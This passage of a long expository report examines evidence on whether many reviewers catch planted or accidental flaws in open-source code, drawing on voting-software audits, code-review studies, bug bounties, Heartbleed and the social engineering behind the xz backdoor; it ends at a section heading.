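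The count of successes is also a little generous, because it includes some cases in which the auditors noticed a malicious change but didn't work out what it would do. One such change could remove a candidate from the final results, although a mistake in the students' own code may have made it harder to analyse. In a real project, a reviewer who says only that some code looks odd may get a reassuring answer from the person who wrote it.

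Several conditions made the audit easier than a real one. The program was short, clean and well commented, and the rules did not allow the students to rewrite large parts of it. Other conditions made it harder. The auditors were students with other classes, and they couldn't see a list of what had changed. Pull request reviewers normally can, which helps considerably as long as the flaw arrives in a change that somebody reviews.

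### Pvote

In 2007, Ka-Ping Yee and David Wagner tested more experienced reviewers on much less code. Yee had designed Pvote, a voting program, to be as secure and easy to verify as possible. For part of an expert review, the researchers planted three bugs in 100 lines of its code, making one easy to find, one of medium difficulty and one hard.

Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013) reproduces Wagner's account of the conditions. The reviewers knew there was at least one bug in those 100 lines. They had a document that explained in detail why the original program was supposed to be secure, and they could ask its developers questions. The researchers warned them to treat the developers as adversaries who "might not always tell the truth." To save time, however, the developers promised to answer honestly when asked about facts the reviewers could have checked themselves, such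 as how the programming language works.

Four reviewers spent a total of about 20 hours searching for the bugs. All four found the easy bug, one found the medium bug, and none found the hard bug.

The four reviewers made five finds in total, but four of those were of the same bug. On average, each reviewer caught 42 per cent of the bugs. With that value of p, the formula predicts that four reviewers would catch 88 per cent, but these four caught two out of three. Three bugs are too few to give a reliable percentage, but unequal difficulty would produce this pattern. After one reviewer had found the easy bug, the other three finds of it added nothing. Having four reviewers helped with the medium bug, which a single reviewer would probably have missed.

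The Pvote reviewers had a reasonable amount of time for such a small piece of code. Twenty hours on 100 lines is equivalent to 200 hours per thousand lines, roughly nine times the effort of a typical inspection at Lucent, which took about 22 person-hours per thousand lines, including the author's time. Some of the Pvote reviewers' time would have gone into understanding the rest of the program, but they also knew where to look.

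The Pvote reviewers commented on trusting the author and on fatigue. Both problems are likely to be worse outside an experiment. The reviewers were explicitly told to distrust the developers, while most people who review a colleague's work have good reason to think the colleague means well. They also rely on the author to explain what the code is for, with no promise that the explanation will be honest. As for fatigue, the Pvote reviewers spent an average of about five hours each on the search, while a maintainer may have to review changes every week for years.

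### Conditions outside the experiments

Reviewers in both voting experiments were looking for sabotage because they had good reason to believe it was there. This matters a great deal, because simply asking reviewers to look for security problems had a strong effect in *Less is More*. Reviewers who expect sabotage also know when to keep going. A Pvote reviewer who had found nothing after three hours knew the job wasn't finished, whereas someone who has spent three hours on an ordinary pull request without finding anything will reasonably approve it. Almost every change that person sees will be harmless, and people are worse at noticing things they rarely encounter.

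Reviewers who know that there is "at least one" flaw may stop looking once they find one. *Less is More* considered whether some participants might have stopped after the first vulnerability because they assumed it was the only one, but allowing for this did not change the experiment's conclusions. The same problem may have weakened the Pvote test, in which all four reviewers found the easy bug and could have felt that they had succeeded.

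The programs were also tiny. The Diebold voting machine software in use at the time of Hack-a-Vote had more than 50,000 lines. Reviewing all of it as intensively as the 100 lines of Pvote would take 10,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work for one person, and even that level of effort did not uncover the hard bug in Pvote. An employee of the company that reviewed the Diebold code said that it would be easy to hide something malicious in a program of that size, and guessed that the chance of it going undetected was 99.9 per cent. A larger program gives an adversary more places to hide a bug and leaves reviewers less time for each line.

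Short deadlines, by contrast, made review harder in the experiments than in real life. A Hack-a-Vote audit ended after a week, but an open project's source code stays available for years. Curious people with no deadline have found many of the security holes in widely used software. This is important evidence for the many-eyes claim, especially for flaws that a careful reader would find with enough patience. It is less reassuring if the adversary can do the damage before anyone finds the flaw.

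The experiments also used fairly weak adversaries. The Rice students had two weeks, and the rules limited how much they could change. Wagner explained that Pvote was not written to conceal anything, and that the researchers added the backdoor only as an afterthought. They did choose a bug that would survive the standard pre-election test, in which officials cast sample votes and check the totals. A patient adversary could study a project's reviewers for months before deciding where to put a flaw. With the same effort, reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of such an adversary's flaws than they did in either experiment.

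Yee concluded from the Pvote review that finding bugs like these would take a larger community of reviewers and more time. That is reasonable for the medium bug, which one of the four reviewers found. If each reviewer has a 25 per cent chance of finding it and misses are independent, 11 reviewers would have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. All four reviewers missed the hard bug, but its difficulty is still very uncertain because four misses are compatible with any detection probability from zero to about 53 per cent. At 25 per cent, 11 reviewers would probably be enough for the hard bug too, but at 1 per cent it would take about 300 to have the same 95 per cent chance.

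## Does widely read open-source code end up with fewer hidden flaws?

The reviewers in those experiments spent hours or days on small programs. Large open-source projects have had far more readers over many years, and their public records show who changed each file, who reviewed the change and when somebody fixed a vulnerability. Researchers have used these records to study whether code that more people handle has fewer flaws, and how long flaws last. Almost all of these flaws were accidental, so the results probably overstate how well reviewers would do against an adversary.

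### Files that many people work on

Some of the best-known results go against the many-eyes claim. In 2009 and 2010, Meneely and Williams published studies of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4, the PHP programming language and Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic. *How many eyeballs does a bug need?* (Datta, Sarkar and colleagues, 2014) reports that files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times more likely to have a vulnerability than files changed by fewer. *Linus's Law* (Favato, Ishitani and colleagues, 2019) found a weaker pattern. Files with more contributors tended to have more flaws in seven popular Java projects, but there was no correlation in almost 100 Python projects.

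These studies counted people who changed the code. Someone who changes ten lines of a file can add a flaw as well as notice one, and may not have read the rest. The results may therefore reflect the effect of many people writing the same file rather than many people checking it.

Meneely and colleagues counted reviewers directly in a 2014 study of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based. They used 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities found after release. They labelled a file "vulnerable" if developers later fixed a publicly catalogued vulnerability in it, according to Thompson's *Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security* (2017). Files with more reviewers were again more likely to be vulnerable, even after allowing for file size.

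Important and complicated files attract more people and also start out with more flaws, so a link between heavy review and vulnerabilities does not show that reviewers make code worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 per cent of a project's central files and 2 per cent of its minor files would contain a vulnerability if nobody reviewed them. If heavy review fixes half of the flawed central files and nobody reviews the minor ones, 20 per cent of the central files and 2 per cent of the minor files will still be vulnerable. The heavily reviewed files are then ten times as likely to be vulnerable, even though review halved their rate. Adjusting for file size only partly solves this, because a short file can be both important and difficult.

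The records also count only the vulnerabilities that somebody found. More readers find more flaws, so a widely read file can have more recorded vulnerabilities than a neglected one even if it contains no more flaws.

One of the Chromium results is harder to dismiss. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously taken part in reviews that fixed vulnerabilities. Projects probably assign experienced reviewers to their riskiest files, which would make those reviewers look less effective than they are. Their files were still less likely to be vulnerable, which suggests that relevant experience helps.

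### Reviews that caught a flaw and reviews that missed one

A fairer comparison is between reviews that caught a security flaw and reviews that missed one. In an early attempt, *A security perspective on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli (2016) examined 71 Chromium reviews in which someone had raised a real security problem. More than two reviewers took part in 39 of these (55 per cent), although the project's rules required only two. The researchers called this initial evidence that more than two reviewers find more security flaws.

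The evidence is weak because the paper doesn't report how many people took part in ordinary reviews. If 55 per cent of all Chromium reviews had more than two reviewers, the larger groups had no advantage. Also, one of the two main reviewers found the flaw in 29 of the 39 cases. Someone else found it in the other ten, which are the clearest examples of extra people helping. In three of those ten, it was a security expert whom a reviewer had called in.

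Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) made a more thorough comparison in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, using Chromium OS, an operating system from the same family of projects. They collected 516 reviews that had caught a security defect and 374 that had missed one, then used a statistical model to see which features of a review were associated with catching the defect.

The number of reviewers made no significant difference to the odds of catching the flaw. Each additional reviewer was associated with 4 per cent higher odds (odds ratio 1.04, p = 0.67), which could easily be chance. The p-value implies that the data are compatible with anything from a 13 per cent fall in the odds to a 25 per cent rise. The study gives no sign of the gains predicted by the simple formula, which assumes that reviewers' misses are independent. Under that assumption, a second reviewer would at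 least double the odds and a third would raise them by at least another half. The study doesn't prove that extra reviewers are useless, because they weren't assigned at random. Authors may invite more people to review difficult changes, which would hide some of the benefit.

Other features mattered more. The odds of catching a flaw were 4.55 times higher when the change was a bug fix, perhaps because reviewers pay closer attention to bug fixes. The odds fell when a change was spread over more directories. Reviewers who had often reviewed the same file did better, but those who had done more reviews overall did worse. Paul and colleagues suggested that fatigue or haste explained the worse performance, and advised projects not to overload their busiest reviewers.

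The type of flaw also made an enormous difference:

| Type of flaw | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination between simultaneous tasks | 109 | 13 |
| Failure to check input | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

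The researchers collected the two groups separately, so these figures aren't detection probabilities, but the contrast between types is large enough to matter. Reviewers tended to catch flaws they could recognise from a few lines of code and to miss those that required running the program or understanding more of it. This unequal difficulty produces correlated misses, and it appeared among working reviewers on a major project. Another reviewer with the same habits would mostly catch more flaws of the types in the top half of the table.

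There is more encouraging evidence that some review is better than none. Thompson analysed a very large sample of GitHub projects and found that those that accepted fewer unreviewed pull requests tended to have fewer security bugs. Projects whose reviewers wrote more comments per pull request had fewer problems overall, but no fewer security bugs. Thompson also looked at projects that introduced code review partway through their history, and found that this may significantly reduce security problems in projects that already have many. Reviewing every change seems to matter more than discussing each one at length.

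### How long flaws survive

According to the many-eyes claim, people will also find flaws quickly. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) tested this on 11 widely used open-source projects. They linked 5,914 vulnerabilities to the changes that fixed them, then used each project's history to estimate when the flawed code had first appeared. They checked the method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origin was already known. Individual estimates were often wrong by years, but the average estimated lifetime was only 117 days too long.

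The average vulnerability lasted 1,501 days, or about four years. The average was about two years in Chromium, nearly five in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), about seven in the encryption software OpenSSL, and almost nine in the network tool tcpdump. According to *Security bug lifetime* (2016), a 2010 analysis by Jon Corbet also found a lifetime of roughly five years for kernel vulnerabilities.

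The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential curve, like radioactive decay. If every new vulnerability followed that curve, developers would fix about 22 per cent within a year, and about 9 per cent would last more than ten years. A flaw that had already survived for four years would, on average, survive for another four, so its past exposure to readers would not have brought it closer to discovery.

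These averages leave out vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet, and they depend on how researchers date the start of a flaw. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues put the median lifetime in Firefox at 308 days, whereas Alexopoulos and colleagues put it at 1,082. Shi and colleagues counted from the most recent change to the affected lines, and never from before 2011. In the sample with known origins, counting from the most recent change made lifetimes look almost a year too short on average, so the longer estimate is probably closer to the truth.

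In *Bug finding is slow in spite of many eyeballs* (2015), Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined records of 30 vulnerabilities from 16 years of the project. On average, they had remained in the code for 2,100 days, or more than five and a half years, and through about 30 releases.

Stenberg said these flaws were not especially tricky, and he thought each was fairly obvious once somebody had spotted it. People had generally run into a problem while using curl, looked for the cause and eventually noticed the security flaw, rather than finding it by reading the code. A planted flaw may not cause any problem for users to investigate.

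### Heartbleed

The best-known long-hidden flaw in important code was in OpenSSL, which a large share of the world's websites used to encrypt their connections. In 2011 Robin Seggelmann, a doctoral student in Germany, contributed a "heartbeat" feature that let one computer check whether another was still connected by sending it a short message to repeat. The code did not check the message's actual length against the length the sender stated. An outsider who overstated the length could make a server send back whatever came next in its memory, which might include passwords or secret keys. An OpenSSL developer reviewed the code and accepted it on the last day of 2011. Neither he nor Seggelmann noticed the missing check.

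Nobody reported the flaw for 27 months, and then two groups found it separately. Neel Mehta of Google had found it by 21 March 2014 while auditing the source code, and Google reported it to OpenSSL on 1 April. Engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found it in the first days of April while improving a testing tool. It became public on 7 April under the name Heartbleed.

Mehta found the flaw by reading published code, which counts in open source's favor. But OpenSSL had only one full-time developer at the time and received about $2,000 a year in donations, and its millions of users had not become reviewers. Finding the flaw took 27 months, which was quick for OpenSSL, where the average vulnerability lasts more than three times as long.

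After Heartbleed, OpenSSL received much more attention. By the end of 2016, its developers were making three times as many changes a month as before, and they had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. A project can have a low vulnerability count because few people have looked for flaws.

Seggelmann said he made an honest mistake, and no evidence has contradicted him. But a deliberate backdoor could look exactly the same, and this flaw got past the one person whose job was to check it.

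### Does code get safer as it ages?

If people keep finding flaws in code and don't add new ones, few should eventually remain. The best early evidence comes from OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) examined 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years. Of these, 87 had been in the code since the start of the study, and people reported 58 of them in the first half of the period and only 28 in the second.

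That is a substantial fall, but it took at least 2.6 years for people to report half of the original vulnerabilities. That period is counted from the release of the first version in the study, so many of the flaws were older. Based on a statistical model, people had found an estimated 68 per cent of the original vulnerabilities by the end of the study, which would leave about 40 in place. Ozment and Schechter also warned that the number of reports depends on how many people are searching and how skilled they are. Nobody had recorded either, so fewer reports could mean fewer flaws or less interest in finding them.

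Shi and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of data on Firefox. They concluded that both had become more secure, although newer developers did not necessarily write safer code. Vulnerabilities did not last as long in Firefox as in OpenBSD, and the researchers thought Firefox's much larger developer community might be one reason. But Firefox had almost ten times as many vulnerabilities as OpenBSD relative to its size. A large community may find each flaw sooner and still leave more flaws in the program at any given time.

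Across the 11 projects that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied, the average age of vulnerabilities when they were fixed rose by about 43 days a year. The researchers thought it more likely that developers were still adding flaws about as fast as they fixed them than that they were adding fewer and clearing out the old ones. In the second case, the distribution of ages should have changed shape, and it didn't. The researchers saw hopeful signs in some projects, especially Chromium, where the age of the code was rising faster than the age of its vulnerabilities. Chromium's oldest code may have matured, or people may have stopped looking for flaws in it, though the researchers doubted that.

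Studies of many projects give little sign that people find flaws quickly. In *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, half of the vulnerabilities stayed unfixed for more than a year. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) reports that vulnerabilities in open-source packages are lasting longer, even though more people may be involved. So code can get safer with age, particularly when its developers work hard at it, but the improvement is slow and may not happen in other projects.

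### Slow repairs in the Linux kernel

Flaws can remain in open-source code long after they are found. Bai, She and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed how kernel bugs move from discovery to repair, using data from syzbot, a Google system that runs automatically generated inputs on the Linux kernel and reports anything that goes wrong. Among 6,946 bugs that developers had fixed, the median time from first crash to fix was 35 days, but 13 per cent took more than a year and the slowest took seven and a half years. On average, about half of the delay came before anyone proposed a fix.

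The median repair time has stayed at roughly three weeks since 2019. Repair times start when a bug is found, so they exclude the years it may already have spent in the code. They also exclude bugs that developers have not fixed. Automated tools have improved a great deal, and in 2026 AI models began finding old flaws in large numbers, but developers have not fixed flaws as fast as they are found.

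Some bug reports also look less serious than they are. About a quarter of the syzbot reports described a seemingly harmless symptom, such as a warning message or a stall. In about one in nine of those cases, the fix changed code that protects the computer's memory. A maintainer with a long queue could reasonably leave such a report until later, and if someone had planted the flaw, the delay would help them.

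Fixes can also leave flaws behind, and at least 4 per cent of those in the survey corrected an earlier fix. According to *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025), developers now usually discover an incomplete kernel security fix within 50 to 200 days, faster than in the past. However, one spelling error in a security fix lasted 1,564 days, even though someone had just studied that code because it was known to be dangerous.

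### Does closed code do any better?

The long lifetimes of flaws in open-source code would be a stronger argument against openness if closed code were clearly safer, but Rescorla's influential 2004 study, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, doesn't show that it is. He could not rule out that people keep finding vulnerabilities in a given program at a constant rate for years. He found no convincing decline for Windows NT 4.0 or Solaris 2.5.1, which were closed, or for FreeBSD 4.0, which was open. The rate did fall for Red Hat 6.2, a version of Linux, but that decline had other possible explanations. Ozment and Schechter considered his data too imprecise about when each flaw first appeared, so this comparison is rough.

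Publishing code also helps attackers, of course. In 2002 Ross Anderson, the security engineer who co-wrote *Programming Satan's Computer*, argued that under ideal conditions the two effects cancel out. His argument uses a model of large programs with many bugs. After t hours of testing, further testing turns up flaws at a rate of about K/t, where K is a constant. Suppose that having the source code makes everyone λ times faster at finding flaws. The defenders' t hours are then worth λt hours, so the rate falls to K/(λt). But each hour of an attacker's time is also worth λ hours, so attackers find flaws at a rate of:

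λ × K/(λt) = K/t

Attackers find flaws at the same rate as before publication. If the source code makes searching ten times faster, for example, defenders leave a tenth as many flaws to find per hour of effort, and attackers put in ten times the effort. Anderson expected real systems to depart from this ideal in either direction. The outcome depends partly on whether defenders do the testing that openness allows and how quickly they fix the flaws they find.

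Openness should help defenders more against a planted flaw than in Anderson's ideal case. The person who planted the flaw already knows where it is, so publishing the code only makes it easier for others to find. Open projects let strangers propose changes, but a company with closed code can also hire an adversary, and fewer outsiders can check that person's work. The advantage still depends on someone reading the right file. OpenSSL's code, for example, was public the whole time it contained Heartbleed.

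## What do bug bounties show about the size of the crowd?

OpenSSL's users were free to read its code but had little reason to. A bug bounty gives outsiders a financial reason. Netscape, which made an early web browser, ran a forerunner in 1995. In today's programmes, an organisation publishes rules about what people may test and how much it pays, and anyone who finds a flaw reports it privately. Staff check that the flaw is real, fix it and pay the first person who reported it. People who report the same flaw later typically get nothing.

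In a bounty programme, hundreds of people may search the same software for years. Each report has a date, and duplicate reports of the same flaw show how far people's searches overlapped.

### What newcomers add

In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (2016), Maillart, Zhao and colleagues used these records to revisit Raymond's law. They collected the rewards from 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a website that hosts bounties for other organisations, from its launch in December 2013 to February 2016.

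Across programmes, the number of finds grew as h^1.10, where h is the number of searchers, so a programme with twice as many searchers had about 2.1 times as many finds. That looks much better than the diminishing returns in the simple formula for extra reviewers.

But the comparison probably makes newcomers look more useful than they are. A large company with many websites will attract more searchers and also have more flaws. The data also cover only rewards, so someone who searched and found nothing would not appear. If everyone counted as a searcher has found at least one flaw, finds will almost inevitably rise with the number of searchers.

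The results for individual searchers are more informative. The chance of someone reaching a k-th find in the same programme fell roughly as k^−1.85, while the total reward for those who got that far rose as k^1.40. Multiplying the two gives a measure of expected payoff:

k^−1.85 × k^1.40 = k^−0.45

By this measure, the expected payoff at the tenth find was about a third of that at the first. Across all programmes together, the expected payoff rose slowly with each find. Searchers therefore did better by moving to new programmes than by continuing to search the same one.

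Many bug hunters did move to newer programmes. Most finds in a programme came within weeks of its launch. The rate then declined roughly as 1/t^0.4, so the rate in week 40 would be about 40 per cent of the rate in week four. In the simplest version of the analysis, each new programme that opened in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme. Younger programmes lost the most, although Maillart and colleagues had expected older ones to.

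Maillart and colleagues considered their results consistent with Raymond's law. They drew on a theory by Brady, Anderson and Ball, in which each tester is like a slightly different environment that exposes different bugs. One person soon runs out of bugs they can find, but someone with other skills can find more. They therefore advised programmes to focus on recruiting newcomers instead of keeping people who had already done well.

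This is good support for Raymond's point about variety, but the researchers didn't know how much time anyone had spent searching. Someone who stops after three finds may have reached the limit of their skill, or may have seen easier money elsewhere. In the second case, a flaw that several people could have found can survive because looking for it isn't worth their time. The evidence also doesn't support the stronger claim that a crowd finds every flaw. Maillart and colleagues expected that there would always be more vulnerabilities to find, as long as someone provided the resources to look for them.

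### A large crowd with a small core

Bounties can be very good value. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of payments for two browsers. Google's Chrome programme paid about $580,000 in 501 bounties, and Mozilla's Firefox programme paid about $570,000 in 190. The programmes accounted for 28 per cent of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24 per cent of those in Firefox's. According to Network Computing, each programme cost about as much per day as one member of a browser security team.

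Each browser's bounty program cost about as much as one employee, and outsiders found about a quarter of the browser's listed vulnerabilities through it. The rest came from elsewhere, despite the rewards on offer. The most common number of rewards per recipient was one.

Outsiders are also useful because they find different kinds of flaws. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, analysed 25,358 valid security reports for Chromium and 6,066 for Firefox, from periods ending in 2022. Outsiders sent in 48 per cent of the Chromium reports and 30 per cent of the Firefox ones. In Chromium, Google's staff and automated tools most often reported code that could read or write outside its proper area of memory, while outsiders most often reported code that used memory after the program had released it. In the Chromium OS study by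 Paul and colleagues, reviews had missed 62 of the 65 flaws of that general type. People who attack the finished program seem to complement people who read proposed changes, much as testers complemented readers in the railway signalling experiment.

The number of people who report flaws can be misleading, because a minority of them may make most of the reports. In *Who are Vulnerability Reporters*, Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues (2021) looked beyond bounties and traced who had reported 4,756 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, PHP, the Apache web server and Mozilla's software, identifying 2,193 people and organisations. About 20 per cent of these, or some 440, had made around 80 per cent of the reports. Reports were most concentrated for Mozilla, where 22 per cent of reporters made 78 per cent of them, and most even for Apache, where 41 per cent made 59 per cent.

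In Linux and Mozilla, roughly half the people who reported a vulnerability in any given year were doing so for the first time. Bounties explained only some of this reporting, since people who had ever received one accounted for at most 2 per cent of the Linux vulnerabilities, compared with up to 55 per cent of Mozilla's.

The most productive reporters tended to specialise. Only 83 of the 2,193 reporters had reported vulnerabilities in more than one of the four projects. Of the 18 who had reported more than 20 Linux vulnerabilities, 13 concentrated on a single broad category, usually security measures such as permissions and cryptography. A project with hundreds of reporters may therefore have only a few who would recognise a particular kind of flaw, and an adversary who plants that kind of flaw mainly has to get past those few.

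### How often two people find the same flaw

Atefi and colleagues found that rediscovery, in which two parties independently find the same flaw, was fairly rare. It would be common if everyone in a crowd tended to find the same things. At least 1,297 outsiders reported vulnerabilities in Chromium's stable releases, the versions that most people use, but only 8.6 per cent of those vulnerabilities were reported by more than one person. For Firefox, the figure was 9.3 per cent.

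These figures understate how much searchers overlap, because nobody else can find a flaw once it is fixed. Developers fixed a fifth of the vulnerabilities within five days of the first report. Atefi and colleagues allowed for this by looking only at flaws that were still unfixed. The chance of a second report was highest in the first few days, fell quickly and then stayed low for a long time. They concluded that a limited number of flaws were quick and easy to find, while others might remain hidden for long periods. This mixture of easy and hard flaws makes the simple formula too optimistic.

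Two teams published estimates of rediscovery in 2017 that seem to conflict. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, and found that more than one party had reported 12.7 per cent of them. The rate varied a lot between products:

| Software | Flaws examined | Share with more than one finder |
|---|---|---|
| Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 21.9% |
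| Firefox, 2012–2016 | 472 | 14.0% |
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | 57 | 3.5% |

The OpenSSL figure is probably too low. Its records credit only one finder for Heartbleed, even though two groups found it independently.

The other team, at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, reported much lower rates. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied 207 flaws that a private research group had found and kept secret, along with the group's methods of exploiting them. They used the group as a stand-in for a government with a stockpile of such flaws. According to CyberScoop, others had discovered 0.87 per cent of a given stockpile after 90 days, 5.7 per cent after a year and 40 per cent after 14 years, the longest period in the data.

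The teams measured different things. Herr and colleagues counted a match when any two parties reported the same flaw to the software's developers. Their data included only flaws that someone had found and chosen to report, which favours flaws that are easy to find. RAND started with flaws that skilled people had selected for use in attacks, about 60 per cent of them in closed software, and counted a match only when one of these flaws became public. RAND could not have known if another government had quietly found the same flaw, so the true rate must be at least somewhat higher.

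Herr and colleagues accepted that these differences explained much of the gap, but they still disagreed with RAND's conclusion that so few flaws would come to light within 90 days. In their own data, the three-month figures were 9.5 per cent for Chrome and 20.2 per cent for Android. Each result could be right for the flaws it covered. RAND's figures are a better guide to backdoors, because there too a skilled person knows about the flaw, keeps quiet and hopes that nobody else notices. RAND put the average life of its flaws at 6.9 years, which suggests that an adversary could reasonably expect to keep a good backdoor secret for years.

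### Why low overlap is both good and bad news

When two searchers find mostly different flaws, the second is clearly adding something. But it also suggests that they have found only a small part of what is there. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next:

estimated total = (finds by A × finds by B) ÷ finds in common

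Suppose that reviewers A and B each find 50 flaws. If 25 are the same, B has found half of A's flaws and presumably about half of all flaws, so the total is about 100. Together they have found 75, which leaves about 25. If only five are the same, the estimated total is 500. They have found more flaws in this case, 95, but about 405 remain.

The estimate assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, and it is too low when they aren't. Suppose there are 1,000 flaws, half with a detection probability of 0.58 and half with 0.02, as in the earlier example. Two searchers would each find about 300 and have 168 in common, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives a total of about 534 flaws, so the searchers would think they had missed about 100 when they had missed 568. High overlap can therefore be falsely reassuring, because it may only mean that both searchers found the easy flaws.

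In *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a joint presentation (Herr, Ablon and colleagues, 2017), Ablon gave two possible explanations for the low overlap in the RAND data. Flaws may be so dense that people rarely find the same one, or they may be hard to find. Herr, Ablon and colleagues noted that if flaws are dense, fixing one gives only modest protection.

Either explanation gives reason to doubt that a crowd will find one particular flaw. A company that wants fewer vulnerabilities benefits whenever a newcomer finds a new one. Against a backdoor, only finding the backdoor counts, and searchers may find other flaws instead. Suppose that 100 searchers each find five flaws at random out of 500. They will send in 500 reports, as many as there are flaws, but on average they will miss 183 of the flaws. This calculation favors the searchers because it assumes that a planted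 flaw is no harder to find than the others.

### Reports written by AI

AI has recently made it much easier to join the crowd of bug hunters. The results changed direction within a few months at curl, the file-transfer program whose old flaws Daniel Stenberg surveyed in 2015.

At first, most of the extra reports were worthless. Brockmeier (2026), *Open source security in spite of AI*, describes a talk in which Stenberg estimated that about one report in six had once described a real security flaw, but that this had fallen to one in 20 or 30. People could ask a chatbot to find a problem, tell it to make the problem sound terrible and submit the result. One report in May 2025 gave convincing technical evidence for a flaw in a function that did not exist. Curl paid from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, so people had a reason to submit even doubtful reports.

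Three or four members of curl's seven-person security team typically reviewed each report, and each spent between half an hour and three hours on it. The team therefore spent 9 to 72 hours per real flaw when one report in six was real, and 38 to 300 hours when one in 25 was. Stenberg tried asking people to declare their use of AI, banning offenders and shaming them publicly, but none of these solved the problem.

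Curl ended its bounty at the end of January 2026. In its new policy, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed bounties for giving people "too strong incentives" to invent problems. The money was probably only part of the cause. In early February Stenberg said that ending the bounty might not make much difference, and an audience member at his talk had seen such reports increase by 600 per cent at a project that had never offered a bounty.

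The reports then improved. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April worthless submissions were no longer a problem. Nearly every report involved AI, and 15 to 16 per cent described a confirmed vulnerability, at least as high a share as before AI. In etn.se's *New problem*, he said the main reason for the improvement was better tools. In May the programmer Willison (2026) quoted him as saying that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day.

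If the April confirmation rate still applied, curl was receiving a valid vulnerability report about once a week, though some would have been duplicates. Stenberg's 2015 survey had covered 30 vulnerabilities from 16 years. People had been reading and testing curl's code for decades, yet many flaws remained. Stenberg had also used AI tools to find more than 100 bugs that other methods had missed, which fits the idea that a new search method finds new kinds of flaws.

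It also makes the number of reports a poor measure of how many reviewers are working independently. Stenberg noticed that curl was now getting very detailed duplicate reports, as we would expect if many people were running similar tools on the same code. The number of people who can judge the reports has hardly grown. Stenberg put the median number of maintainers for an open-source project at one. A correct warning about a backdoor could arrive promptly and then wait behind dozens of other reports, many of them also correct.

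### Flaws that earn no reward

These records cover only flaws that somebody found, and the way bounties work affects which flaws those are. A searcher normally has to demonstrate that a flaw causes a security problem. Someone who just finds a piece of code odd, or thinks a contributor is behaving strangely, can't claim a reward. Because only the first report of a flaw earns money, searchers also have a reason to look for flaws that are quick to find and then move on. Higher rewards for serious flaws help, but searchers still have to work out where to look.

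Paid searchers don't always look where attackers do. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 Chromium and 18 Firefox vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. In Firefox, the component where attackers exploited the most vulnerabilities was one where outsiders rarely reported any. This could be chance, given so few cases, but an adversary who reads a programme's published rules and past reports could deliberately choose a neglected component.

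Many bounty hunters also work without the source code. HackerOne's programmes included Twitter and the Russian social network VKontakte, and outsiders mostly had to test their websites by using them. Such tests could miss a backdoor that responds only to a secret known to its author, however many people ran them. Someone who did find it could collect the reward by showing what it does, without asking who wrote the code or whether the flaw was deliberate.

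## Who caught the backdoors that were planted in open-source software?

Records of quite a few exposed backdoors in open-source software show who noticed each one, how, and after how long. The xz backdoor is the best documented. The attacker spent more than two years preparing it, and an engineer working on something else found it about five weeks after its release.

### How a stranger became a maintainer of xz

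Xz is a set of file-compression tools that many Linux systems depend on. Lasse Collin designed its file format, with some help, between 2005 and 2008, and was still maintaining xz in 2021. He had done so for close to 20 years, apparently without pay, according to an interview in NPR's *One engineer may have saved the world from a massive cyber attack* (2024). About ten people were active on the project's chat channel. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, suggest that this small community and single developer made xz an appealing target.

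In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent the xz project a small, harmless improvement. More followed, and the early ones still look fine, according to the programmer Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Tan also reviewed other people's code reasonably well. Much of Tan's work over the next two years was on documentation and translations, which built a record of steady help without attracting close scrutiny.

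In April 2022 other strangers began pressuring Collin. A person calling himself Jigar Kumar complained that Collin was taking too long to accept Tan's work, although Collin had already accepted four of Tan's changes. Another, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained a related version of xz. Collin explained that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do and that xz was an unpaid hobby. Ens replied that it was "important to be aware of your own limits" and suggested handing part of the project to someone else. Cox thinks the attacker probably invented both people, because many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data.

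The pressure seems to have worked. At the end of June, Collin wrote that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already", and by the end of the year Tan could change the code directly. The Intercept (2024) noted that a co-maintainer could add code without anyone else's approval. Tan then published releases, answered users' questions, received bug reports and ran the project's website.

Przymus and Durieux found only eight malicious changes among Tan's contributions, all from 2024. Anyone judging by past work would have had good reason to trust Tan.

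### Five weeks in circulation

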